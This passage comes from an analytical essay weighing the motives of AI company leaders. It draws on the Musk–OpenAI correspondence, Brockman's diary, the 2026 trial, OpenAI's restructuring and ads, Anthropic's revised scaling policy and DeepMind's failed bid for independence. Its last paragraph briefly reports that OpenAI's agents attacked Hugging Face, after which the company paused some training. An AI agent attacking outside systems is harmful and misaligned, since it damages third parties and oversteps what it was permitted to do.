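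Musk also wanted more than half of the shares and the post of chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024), which published the correspondence. OpenAI says he told the others on a call that he didn't care about the shares themselves but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. Both stories come from his opponents in a lawsuit. A text message from September 2017 supports the claim about shares, describing him as fairly immovable on holding 50% to 60%.

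In 2016 Musk said that no one person should control AI, but 17 months later he asked for that control himself for the time being. The gap between his public aim and his private demand is wider than any other founder's in the record. Cowen thinks each of these men trusts only himself with AGI, and if Musk did, he may not have seen a gap.

### The letter of 20 September

Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter headed "Honest Thoughts" on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that although he said he didn't want to control the final AGI, the negotiation had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important" to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. They feared that he would keep control as AGI came closer, whatever he intended at the time.

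They were just as blunt with Altman, telling him they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for what a system tries to minimise. They said he cared a great deal about the title of chief executive and that his reasons for wanting it kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and "How does it connect to your political goals?"

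Brockman and Sutskever had worked closely with Altman for almost two years, yet they wrote in their letter that they could not tell what he wanted. This is a reason to doubt outsiders who claim to know. It is also some evidence that he had a hidden motive, though weaker than it seems, because he would have been just as hard to read if he hadn't decided what he wanted. The letter also praised him, admitting that the two had been ready to set aside the question of who would control AGI in the long term while Altman "stood his ground" against Musk. He could have done so to prevent a dictatorship or because he wanted the top job himself.

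In a 2017 email to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had stopped worrying about who controlled AGI because their own shares seemed good enough. They also admitted that they had not told the full truth during the talks over OpenAI's structure. These admissions are easier to believe because they were embarrassing and Musk and Altman could use them against Brockman and Sutskever.

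Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was "a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The archive contains no reply from Altman to the questions about his motives. Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages childish at times, and wanted ten days away to decide how far he could work with them. Altman had also mentioned a possible donation of about $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

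One reader of the archive accused Altman of turning a fair question into a grievance against the people who asked it. It looks that way, but our only evidence is a few lines Zilis wrote for Musk, and Altman may have answered his colleagues in person.

### Brockman's journal

A journal is better evidence than a letter in one respect, because its author isn't trying to persuade anyone. Brockman's journal became the most quoted document of the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly brought up the line "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

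Reporters disagree about when Brockman wrote about making $1 billion. Local News Matters dates it to August 2017, when the founders were openly discussing shares, and Brockman and Sutskever had proposed 11% each for themselves and a bare majority for Musk. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, places it days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would look much worse. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* gives August 2018. Brockman testified that he was at "a fork in the road" at the time, deciding whether to hand OpenAI to Musk or raise money without him. August 2017 fits that testimony best, because Musk had left the board by February 2018.

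In court Brockman said reading the entries aloud was "very painful" but that he wasn't ashamed of them. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026), he described the journal as a stream of consciousness, not a plain log of what he did or felt. That description is convenient for him, but many people do write diaries that way.

The line about a billion dollars is weaker evidence than Molo wanted. The entries he used ran from 2015 to 2023, according to Random Chaos' *Musk's lawyers grill OpenAI's Brockman over diary entries revealing profit motives*, and a lawyer who can search eight years of someone's diary will usually find a sentence about money. If the chance of writing such a line in those years were 95% for a man who worked mainly for money and 60% for a man who worked mainly for other reasons, the likelihood ratio would be only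 about 1.6. The September letter is stronger evidence, because in it Brockman admitted that money had changed what he did. His stake is now worth almost $30 billion, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports.

By 6 November 2017, the talks with Musk had failed, and he was pressing the others to fold OpenAI into Tesla. Brockman wrote in his diary that day that he and Sutskever had agreed they "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He ranked a for-profit with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something of their own last. He wrote that they couldn't tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote, "the true answer is that we want him out".

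Musk's lawyers quoted the most damaging of these lines, including one in which Brockman called it "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts. In context, Brockman was working out what he could honestly say and rejecting an option because he thought it would be wrong. The extracts also show Sutskever arguing that it would be morally wrong to push Musk out, and Altman saying he mostly wanted Brockman and Sutskever to be happy and undistracted.

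OpenAI insists that nobody lied to Musk and that his staff knew Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit. Brockman testified that he had never committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). That may be literally true. Zilis told Musk on 22 September that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to give a guarantee, but OpenAI says they never gave one. In January 2018, however, Brockman wrote to Musk that they must "try our best to remain a non-profit", and called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He didn't mention that the nonprofit had been his second choice in November, and so let Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, think he was keener on it than he was.

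Other motives appear in the same pages. When Musk said that nobody would give them $10 billion, Brockman looked forward to showing that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at". Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's line about wanting the b-corp but left out the next one, "honestly we also want to get back to work". In another entry, quoted in CTech's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial*, he asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose. Within a few months, Brockman wrote about money, pride, conscience, the fear of a tyrant, and his wish to be left alone to build.

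### What they said under oath

The trial took three weeks in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk spent three days on the stand and sometimes lost his temper, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). He argued that he had given money for a charity and that the others had duped him. He said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had also founded a competitor, xAI, that year and that he was suing to damage a rival.

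Musk and OpenAI could each be right about the other's motives even if they misdescribe their own. Musk registered a for-profit company in September 2017 as a possible successor to OpenAI, so he can't have objected to profit as such. But he also gave OpenAI $38 million and got no shares, so he had a real grievance as well as a commercial motive.

Altman testified on 12 May in response to the charge that he "stole a charity" (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Asked about former colleagues who had called him dishonest, he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026). A witness in his position could hardly have said anything else, so the answer has almost no value as evidence.

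The colleagues' testimony matters more, and it concerns Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Sutskever and Brockman, who had asked in 2017 what Altman wanted, had by then reached opposite conclusions about him. Sutskever sat on the board that removed him, while Brockman left and came back with him. The complaint had changed little in six years. In 2017 it was that Altman's stated reasons kept changing, and in 2023 colleagues said he had made false statements. If his critics are right, we should give less weight to everything Altman says about his own motives, including his account of why he came back.

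Testimony that Altman misled people shows how he gets his way, but it doesn't establish what he wants or whether he has a secret purpose. People mislead colleagues to protect a plan, beat a rival, avoid a quarrel or keep a job they enjoy.

### What the jury and the judge decided

On 18 May 2026 nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They took less than two hours, WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the case.

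Musk had three years to sue over breach of charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sued in 2024, so the alleged harm had to occur after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. The jury decided it came earlier. A third claim failed along with these two, according to *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman* (Field, 2026).

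The jurors never considered whether the founders had misused Musk's donations or broken promises to him to enrich themselves, because he had sued too late, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, though no court has found that they stole it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", though the jury made no finding about that.

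Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because when a time limit ran out is a question of fact. She had seen so much evidence for the jury's answer that she was ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that by July his company xAI had taken a separate trade-secrets dispute with OpenAI to the same court.

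Even a ruling on the merits would not have settled anyone's motive. If a court had found that Altman and Brockman broke a promise to Musk, they might have broken it out of greed or because they thought only a rich company could keep AGI from Google. A ruling in their favour would also have been consistent with greed, since they could have sought wealth without breaking a promise.

One part of the verdict does bear on concealment. The jury found that Musk knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The emails show that the founders were not hiding OpenAI's new profit-making arm from him by 2019, whatever they hid in late 2017. In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the announcement and asked for changes. Musk's recorded response, after the news broke, was to ask Altman to make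 clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new arm.

### One plan or a string of arguments

The founders considered at least six structures in four years. If Altman or anyone else had intended from the start to turn the charity into a company he controlled, the emails should instead show them moving fairly steadily towards it.

| When | What they discussed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
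| 2015 | A nonprofit under Y Combinator, paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock | Musk objected, and OpenAI started as an independent nonprofit |
| July 2017 | A merger with Cerebras, a chip start-up | By March 2018 they were only waiting to test its chip |
| August to September 2017 | A for-profit company under Musk's initial control | Brockman and Sutskever objected, and Musk ended the talks |
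| Autumn 2017 to February 2018 | Joining Tesla, which would pay for the research | The others refused, and Musk left |
| January 2018 | Selling digital tokens to the public | Safety staff worried about it, Musk rejected it, and they dropped it |
| March 2018 to March 2019 | A company with capped returns for investors, under the nonprofit's control | They adopted it |

Different people pushed for profit at different times. In November 2015, Musk thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. In September 2017, Altman said he was happy with the nonprofit, while Brockman and Sutskever wanted to move away from it. The cap on returns was 50 times the investment in a March 2018 message and 100 times a year later.

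The founders' aims changed much less than the structures. From the first email onwards, they wanted to build AGI themselves and to do it before Google, but they argued about nearly everything else. Brockman's three steps of July 2017 come closest to a plan, and he put question marks against the last one. This supports Altman's 2025 remark that the early company had no real plan.

People who read the archive drew different lessons from it. One commenter, who had seen leaked emails from similar situations, thought that people at the top fly "by the seat of their pants" and never discuss long-range strategy. Another called this overstated, because Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and had both met him in 2015. The second commenter is right that the two men thought hard about the danger, but it is not well documented that they had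 a long-term plan for developing the technology.

### What the record does for each account

The private letters most weaken the version of the hidden-plan account in which AI leaders made up the danger to promote ChatGPT. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to one another about extinction and dictatorship when they had nothing to sell, which is reason enough to reject the claim that they invented the danger as advertising.

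The documents don't rule out that someone wanted lasting personal power, but they contain accusations rather than a written plan. Brockman and Sutskever suspected Musk, and all of them suspected Hassabis. Musk's demands make the suspicion of him reasonable, but he offered in writing to let his control lapse, and the founders never found out whether he would have kept his word. The evidence against Altman in the documents consists of questions and a dispute over a title.

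The founders did conceal some things, but less than these theories require. For some weeks, Brockman and Sutskever hid from their main donor that they wanted him gone, and the founders gave the public nobler reasons for openness than they gave each other. People negotiating over money often do this. It is a reason to trust their public explanations a little less, but not to infer a master plan.

The private argument for building AI closely matches the public one, which supports those who take the published plans at face value. In May 2015 Altman privately gave Musk much the same reasons for building AI that Zuckerberg and Amodei were still giving publicly in 2026. This is good evidence that the founders were sincere but weak evidence that they followed a plan, since they improvised the steps and structures.

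Private documents strengthen the case for rivalry more than for any other motive. Google or DeepMind comes up whenever OpenAI's founders discuss pay, hardware, hiring or legal form, and Musk left mainly because he thought OpenAI would lose to Google. In December 2018, he put its chance of staying relevant at "0%. Not 1%". In the same email, he regretted that humanity's future was now in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out. He seems to have seen losing as almost the same thing as catastrophe, which suggests that distrust drives the race more than a simple love of winning does.

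Enjoyment of building shows up least in these documents. Sutskever's updates contain some of it. He called it "magical" that programs could improve by competing with copies of themselves, and he sent Musk a video of the Dota program doing something clever. But we should expect the documents to show little enjoyment even if the founders felt a great deal of it. Musk was suing over money and promises, so his lawyers looked for entries about those and had no need to show that the founders liked programming.

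### Who chose the documents

Musk and OpenAI both chose evidence that helped their case. Musk's lawyers quoted him from a September 2017 call as wanting OpenAI to stay "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI published the fuller notes, in which he was asking how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of company without losing the moral high ground. OpenAI's extracts from the journal also have gaps, and it published them in a post in which it accuses Musk of harassment. The company also blacked out parts of the emails it released.

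Even simple facts, such as who wrote a message and when, can differ between copies. OpenAI attributes the message about Musk's 50% to 60% to Zilis, while the archive attributes it to Brockman. OpenAI's version also shows Altman's cheerful reply to the September letter as sent in the same minute as Musk's angry one, but the court's copy shows that Altman waited until the next morning. The delay makes his reply look more like a decision not to engage than the thoughtless response it would seem if he had sent it instantly.

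The founders kept some of their most important conversations out of writing. Musk usually suggested a call when a subject became delicate. In December 2018, Altman told Musk he would "prefer not to put either of those in email", referring to fundraising and hardware. Nobody has produced a written plan to seize power in two years of litigation, but that proves little about whether the founders had such a plan if they knew which subjects to discuss only by phone.

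The record is also old, and nearly all of it describes OpenAI when it was a small laboratory short of money. By the time of the trial, the company was worth $852 billion. Success on that scale may have changed Altman's motives, so what he wanted in 2015 may not be a guide to what he wants now.

No comparable record is known for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, where no lawsuit between founders has forced one of them to read his diary to a jury. Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg therefore look better in the written evidence than Altman, Brockman and Musk, but we can't tell how much of that difference would remain if their private messages became public too.

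## Whether their plans have held over time

Amodei's and Hassabis's messages are private, but anyone can compare what their companies promised with what the companies later did. Leaders following a long-term strategy would probably revise their published plans in response to new evidence, while leaders who were improvising would probably keep their promises only until doing so hurt their companies.

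### OpenAI's legal form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and on 28 October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remains in control and holds shares worth about $130 billion.

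The plans changed mainly because AI cost far more than the founders had expected. OpenAI says that at the start it "did not contemplate products, a business model", or a need for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute. The founders' emails support this, showing that the founders tried one structure after another as costs grew.

Removing the cap on investors' returns is harder to defend than seeking more money. Under the 2019 terms, returns above 100 times an early investment would have gone to the nonprofit. Now all shareholders benefit proportionally from any increase in value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Suppose an early investor put in $1 billion and AGI made the stake worth $300 billion. Under the cap, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $200 billion. Without it, the investor keeps everything. The cap would have made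 no difference if the stake had grown only twentyfold. OpenAI had promised to limit returns if it succeeded beyond anything investors were used to, and it withdrew that promise once they had begun to take such success seriously.

In exchange, the nonprofit got about 26% of OpenAI, and it will get more if the company's value passes a certain milestone. Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. That puts OpenAI's total value at about $500 billion.

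OpenAI presents its restructuring as continuity. Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that OpenAI "started as a nonprofit, remains one today, and will continue to be one". The parent organisation has remained a nonprofit, but outsiders helped to keep it one. A fierce backlash made OpenAI alter an earlier attempt at conversion, according to Built In's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?*. In a statement carried by MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025), OpenAI also said it had made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

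Competitive pressure best explains the changes to OpenAI's structure, since each one made it easier to raise money. A plan by Altman to turn a charity into a fortune would explain roughly where OpenAI ended up, but not the ten years of false starts or why the nonprofit still controls the company. The 2019 change fits OpenAI's published plan, because it capped investors' returns and kept the nonprofit in control. The removal of the cap in 2025 is harder to reconcile with that plan, since Altman was still citing the cap as a safeguard in February 2023.

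OpenAI acknowledges that its thinking has changed. Many people around the company at first thought only a few trustworthy people should have AI, but OpenAI now says it wants to put AGI in everyone's hands. Altman's 2015 proposal of five overseers supports this account, although he had dropped the idea by the time OpenAI launched.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". A year later, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that employees had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

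If employees expected ChatGPT to attract at most 100,000 users, they thought they were releasing a demonstration, even though the launch now seems like the first step in a plan to turn a laboratory into a consumer giant. Hassabis took it as an attack, telling his biographer that week, "They've parked the tanks in my front yard", according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). Altman may have hoped for more than his staff did, though he has also said that he loses sleep over the idea that launching ChatGPT was already a terrible mistake.

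Hao and Warzel also reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT's launch because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic did have one but was holding it back. If the report is right, rivalry explains the timing, and Anthropic's restraint did not stop OpenAI's leaders from feeling they were in a race.

ChatGPT's launch also fits OpenAI's stated policy of releasing AI early and in small steps. Altman published his main defence of that policy after the launch, in February 2023, but OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, so he didn't invent the policy to justify ChatGPT.

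### Altman and advertising

At a Harvard event in 2024, Altman volunteered that he hated ads because they set a company's interests somewhat against those of its users. He called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a "last resort", according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026).

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that Fidji Simo would run its applications business. She had built Facebook's mobile advertising and then Instacart's, as Analytics India Magazine pointed out. Altman later said Instagram had changed his mind about ads because its ads had led him to things he was glad to have bought, Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot* reported. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test ads on the free version of ChatGPT and a new $8-a-month one. Altman explained that many people want to use a lot of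 AI and don't want to pay, according to Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*.

Altman broke no promise, since a last resort is something a person may eventually use. But if ads were the last resort, we would expect him to say that the alternatives had failed. Instead, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) supplied that explanation in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, noting that OpenAI had burned through about $8 billion in 2025. The reasons Altman gave were already true in 2024, when people disliked paying for software and Instagram sold ads. The financial pressure had grown since then, so it is the better explanation.

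Competition probably mattered as well. OpenAI had been preparing ads when Altman declared a "code red" on 2 December 2025 and told staff to put everything into improving ChatGPT. This delayed the ads, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Altman would have been reluctant to wait if he cared mainly about revenue. His decision is consistent with fear of losing users to a better product, but also with simply wanting ChatGPT to be good.

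OpenAI has partly answered Altman's old objection to ads by promising that they won't influence ChatGPT's answers. But a company that earns money from ads still has a reason to keep people talking to its chatbot longer than is useful to them, which is close to what bothered Altman in 2024.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's early reluctance to push the frontier is hard to use as a test of whether its plans have held, because the company never published a promise to stay behind the frontier. If its leaders did give early investors that impression, as critics say, Anthropic never had to explain when or why this changed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is much better evidence, because Anthropic published it and has logged every change.

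The first version, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards if tests showed that a model had reached a certain capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

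The table lists the main changes since then, taken from Anthropic's announcements and the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date and version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Full tests every six months instead of every three | A threshold for AI that can speed up AI research |
| March 2025 (2.1) | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
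| May 2025 (2.2) | Safeguards need not stop theft by sophisticated insiders | – |
| February 2026 (3.0) | No unconditional promise to pause | Regular public reports on risk, and published safety goals |
| April 2026 (3.2) | – | The trust that oversees Anthropic can demand outside review of those reports |

Anthropic announced the changes, and they did not all go in one direction, which supports the view that it has an open plan. It also admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others, and it keeps that admission on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

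The timing of some changes is less reassuring. In May 2025, just as Anthropic had to start meeting its own requirement for safeguards against model theft, it relaxed the requirement so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned, perhaps rightly, that biological misuse would need many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get that access by tricking the model than by stealing it.

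Something similar happened before version 3.0. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming hard to say with confidence. Two weeks later it dropped the pledge to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so a model might be near a threshold without anyone being able to show that it had crossed it. Second, governments had done less about safety than the company had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. According to a RAND report, security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic added that it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily,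 but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

These are real discoveries, and Anthropic probably didn't make up the first, because a company whose safety policy depends on tests gains little by admitting that the tests can't settle the question. But Anthropic's explanation also cites competitors, which it already knew about in 2023. In the July 2026 version, it argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up a promise because of something it expected to happen.

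An Anthropic board member defended the company's new flexibility as an alternative to tying itself to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, and the ropes would have been useless if he could have untied them. The defence would be stronger if Anthropic had discovered that its original commitments were the wrong ones. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, says something like this. He thinks the original strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post about how far the company broke its word. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

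Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that the model was safe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, which Anthropic would have to match. If the race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it paused some work in the summer of 2026.

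A leader who cared mostly about keeping up with rivals would almost certainly have dropped the original pledge once it was about to constrain him, but a sincere leader might have dropped it too, for the reasons Anthropic gave. If we put those chances at 90% and 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 in favour of rivalry, which is weak evidence. The remaining promise could be stronger evidence, because a leader who mainly wanted to win would not use up a clear lead on safety work.

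By the time Anthropic weakened its pledge, the policy had achieved much of the influence the company wanted it to have on other companies and on laws. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and says that laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. Anthropic had predicted this influence in its published plan, but not that it would lose faith in the part of the policy that was meant to stop it.

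### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Three years later, the Guardian was still asking about the board in an article titled *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, and DeepMind would not say who sat on it.

DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing people familiar with the matter, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

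DeepMind never publicly explained why the talks failed. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "explored different structures" over the years and was proud to have operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team.

Hassabis also expected AI to mature in a scientific laboratory before the public saw it, and that expectation failed even faster. It depended on nobody else releasing a good enough system first, and OpenAI released one in November 2022.

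At Stanford in June 2026, the university's president, Jonathan Levin, asked Hassabis what had gone according to plan and what had not. McDowell records that Hassabis said the broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well" and talked about games and science. He said that chess had taught him to break ambitious plans into manageable steps, and his scientific plan does look like a series of such steps. But chess players also prepare for their opponents' replies, and Hassabis seems to have had no plan for an owner who refused him independence or a rival who released early.

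His request to Google for a nonprofit structure is fairly good evidence of what he wanted. Someone who simply disliked having a boss would also have asked for independence, since it would have given him more power as well as more safety, but he would more naturally have asked for shares or a guaranteed budget. His decision to stay after Google refused is harder to interpret. If he was motivated by enjoyment of the work, we would expect him to stay, since Google had the chips and the researchers. He may also have thought that leaving would only put someone less careful in charge. The standards body he proposed in 2026 looks like a second attempt to get outside oversight, five years after the first one failed.

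### Saying different things to different people

Some of the leaders' statements conflict only because the facts changed. Before November 2023, Altman often pointed out that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board did fire him that month, but he returned as CEO within days, and he later admitted that this check on his power had not worked in practice.

Conflicting statements made at the same time are more revealing. In November 2026, Altman boasted about OpenAI's coming models a day after publishing his essay on limiting superintelligence. OpenAI has also worried publicly that people may become emotionally attached to its chatbots. Yet in 2024 it gave ChatGPT a voice that reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson's in *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his software. OpenAI denied imitating Johansson.

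Observers have explained Altman's inconsistency in three ways. Some think he deliberately picks whatever message will advance a goal he keeps to himself. Others think he deceives himself and sincerely believes whatever his current position requires. A third group thinks he wants to please people and tells each audience what it would like to hear.

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 makes it look less likely that he is calculating. His colleagues told one another about their dealings with him, and their distrust led to the dismissal. A calculating man would have been careful around people who might do that. However, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

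A leader who deceives himself would likely tell everyone the same thing at any given time, and change it for everyone when his interests change. Altman's reversal on advertising fits this well. He warmed to ads in public interviews over more than a year, as his company's need for money grew, and he may really have come to like them.

A wish to please best explains why colleagues complained, in 2017 and again in 2023, that they couldn't rely on what he told them. If he simply adjusts to whoever is listening, we can learn more from his statements about his listeners than about him. But we mostly know about cases in which he wanted something from the listener, where we can't tell whether he was pleasing people or manipulating them. It would help to know whether he also tells people what they want to hear when he has nothing to gain.

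Meta also seemed to contradict itself for years because its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, played down AGI while Zuckerberg said the company was building it. The two men disagreed, so both could have been sincere.

### How a motive can drift

A founder may start a company for one reason and run it ten years later for another without deciding to switch. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called this the functional autonomy of motives. His example was a man who goes to sea to earn a living and comes to love it. Later he becomes a wealthy banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea.

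The founder of an AI company could start out wanting AGI to go well and, after some years, mind losing for its own sake. He might conclude that he can influence AGI only by leading the field, so he needs money, chips and good researchers, and he spends most of his days getting them. Journalists and investors judge him by whether he is ahead, because they can measure that but not whether AGI is going well. He hires people who like to win, and some of those who cared most about the original aim leave, as Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI.

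A founder can give up much of his restraint without any single decision looking like a betrayal. If each compromise gives up a tenth of the restraint that is left, about 53% remains after six, and he can truthfully say that he never gave up more than a little at a time. He may not notice the total himself, just as Bem and McConnell's volunteers didn't notice that their opinions had changed.

Altman's later conduct could reflect a hidden plan or a gradual change in motives, and his early private messages should help distinguish the two. If he had a hidden plan, those messages should contain the later goal. If his motives drifted, they should match his early public aims, and later messages should focus more on winning. The OpenAI emails fit drift better than a hidden plan. But the founders were trying to beat Google from the first day, so the desire to win can't have developed entirely later.

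It is also unclear whether the AI race changed Hassabis. TBPN Digest describes him as daydreaming about retiring to the Institute for Advanced Study, a quiet research centre in Princeton, but too competitive to leave the race. ChatGPT may have brought out a motive he had always had. He was competing at chess as a child, and DeepMind may have looked like a calm scientific institute mainly because it had no serious rival.

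### Adapting the means or replacing the goal

Good strategists also change course, so abandoning a step doesn't prove that a leader has abandoned his goal or never had a plan. Suppose a captain sets out to deliver medicine to an island. If he takes a longer route to avoid a storm, he is adapting. He may still be adapting if he sells half the medicine to buy a faster ship, as long as he then delivers more than he could have with the old one. But if he keeps buying faster ships and never delivers any medicine, acquiring ships has become his goal, even if he still says it is delivering medicine.

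To tell the difference, we can ask what the abandoned step was for, whether anything else now serves that purpose, and what the leader learned between making the promise and dropping it. We can also look at which parts of the plans changed. In all three companies, the plans to build have survived, while most of the restraints on the builders have been dropped or weakened. Adapting to new facts would not usually produce such a lopsided result, but competition would, because restraints slow a company down.

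Hassabis has kept to his plans best. Google refused the independent structure he wanted, and he has kept looking for something that would serve the same purpose.

After 2023, Anthropic learned things that bear on whether its pledge could work, and it explained them. Like the old pledge, its risk reports and outside reviews inform the public about how dangerous a model is, but they don't make Anthropic stop, which was the pledge's other purpose. The company has therefore kept its stated goal but removed one of the main ways outsiders could have caught it abandoning that goal.

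The case that OpenAI has kept to its plan is weaker. Adding a for-profit arm in 2019 adapted the plan, since the founders needed far more money than donors would give, and a cap on investors' returns protected the nonprofit's purpose. Removing the cap in 2025 brought in more money but took away that protection. The nonprofit's shares will fund charitable work, which serves part of the cap's purpose. But the cap was also meant to weaken the temptation to chase unlimited profit, and nothing has replaced that safeguard.

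None of this proves that Altman has a new goal. OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity is so broad that hardly any change of method could contradict it, so we learn very little if the company says it has stayed true to its mission.

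## What leaders give up when their aims conflict

OpenAI has to choose between releasing a model in October and holding it back, even though it can describe almost any decision as good for humanity. The leading companies faced several choices like that in 2026. How much we can learn about a leader from such a choice depends on what was lost, who lost it, and what his company got in return.

Suppose a new model adds $10 billion a year to its maker's revenue (an invented figure). A two-week delay would then cost about $0.4 billion, a six-week delay about $1.2 billion and a four-month delay about $3.3 billion. These rough estimates leave out customers who move to a rival during the delay and never come back.

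### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios, the company said on 18 August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

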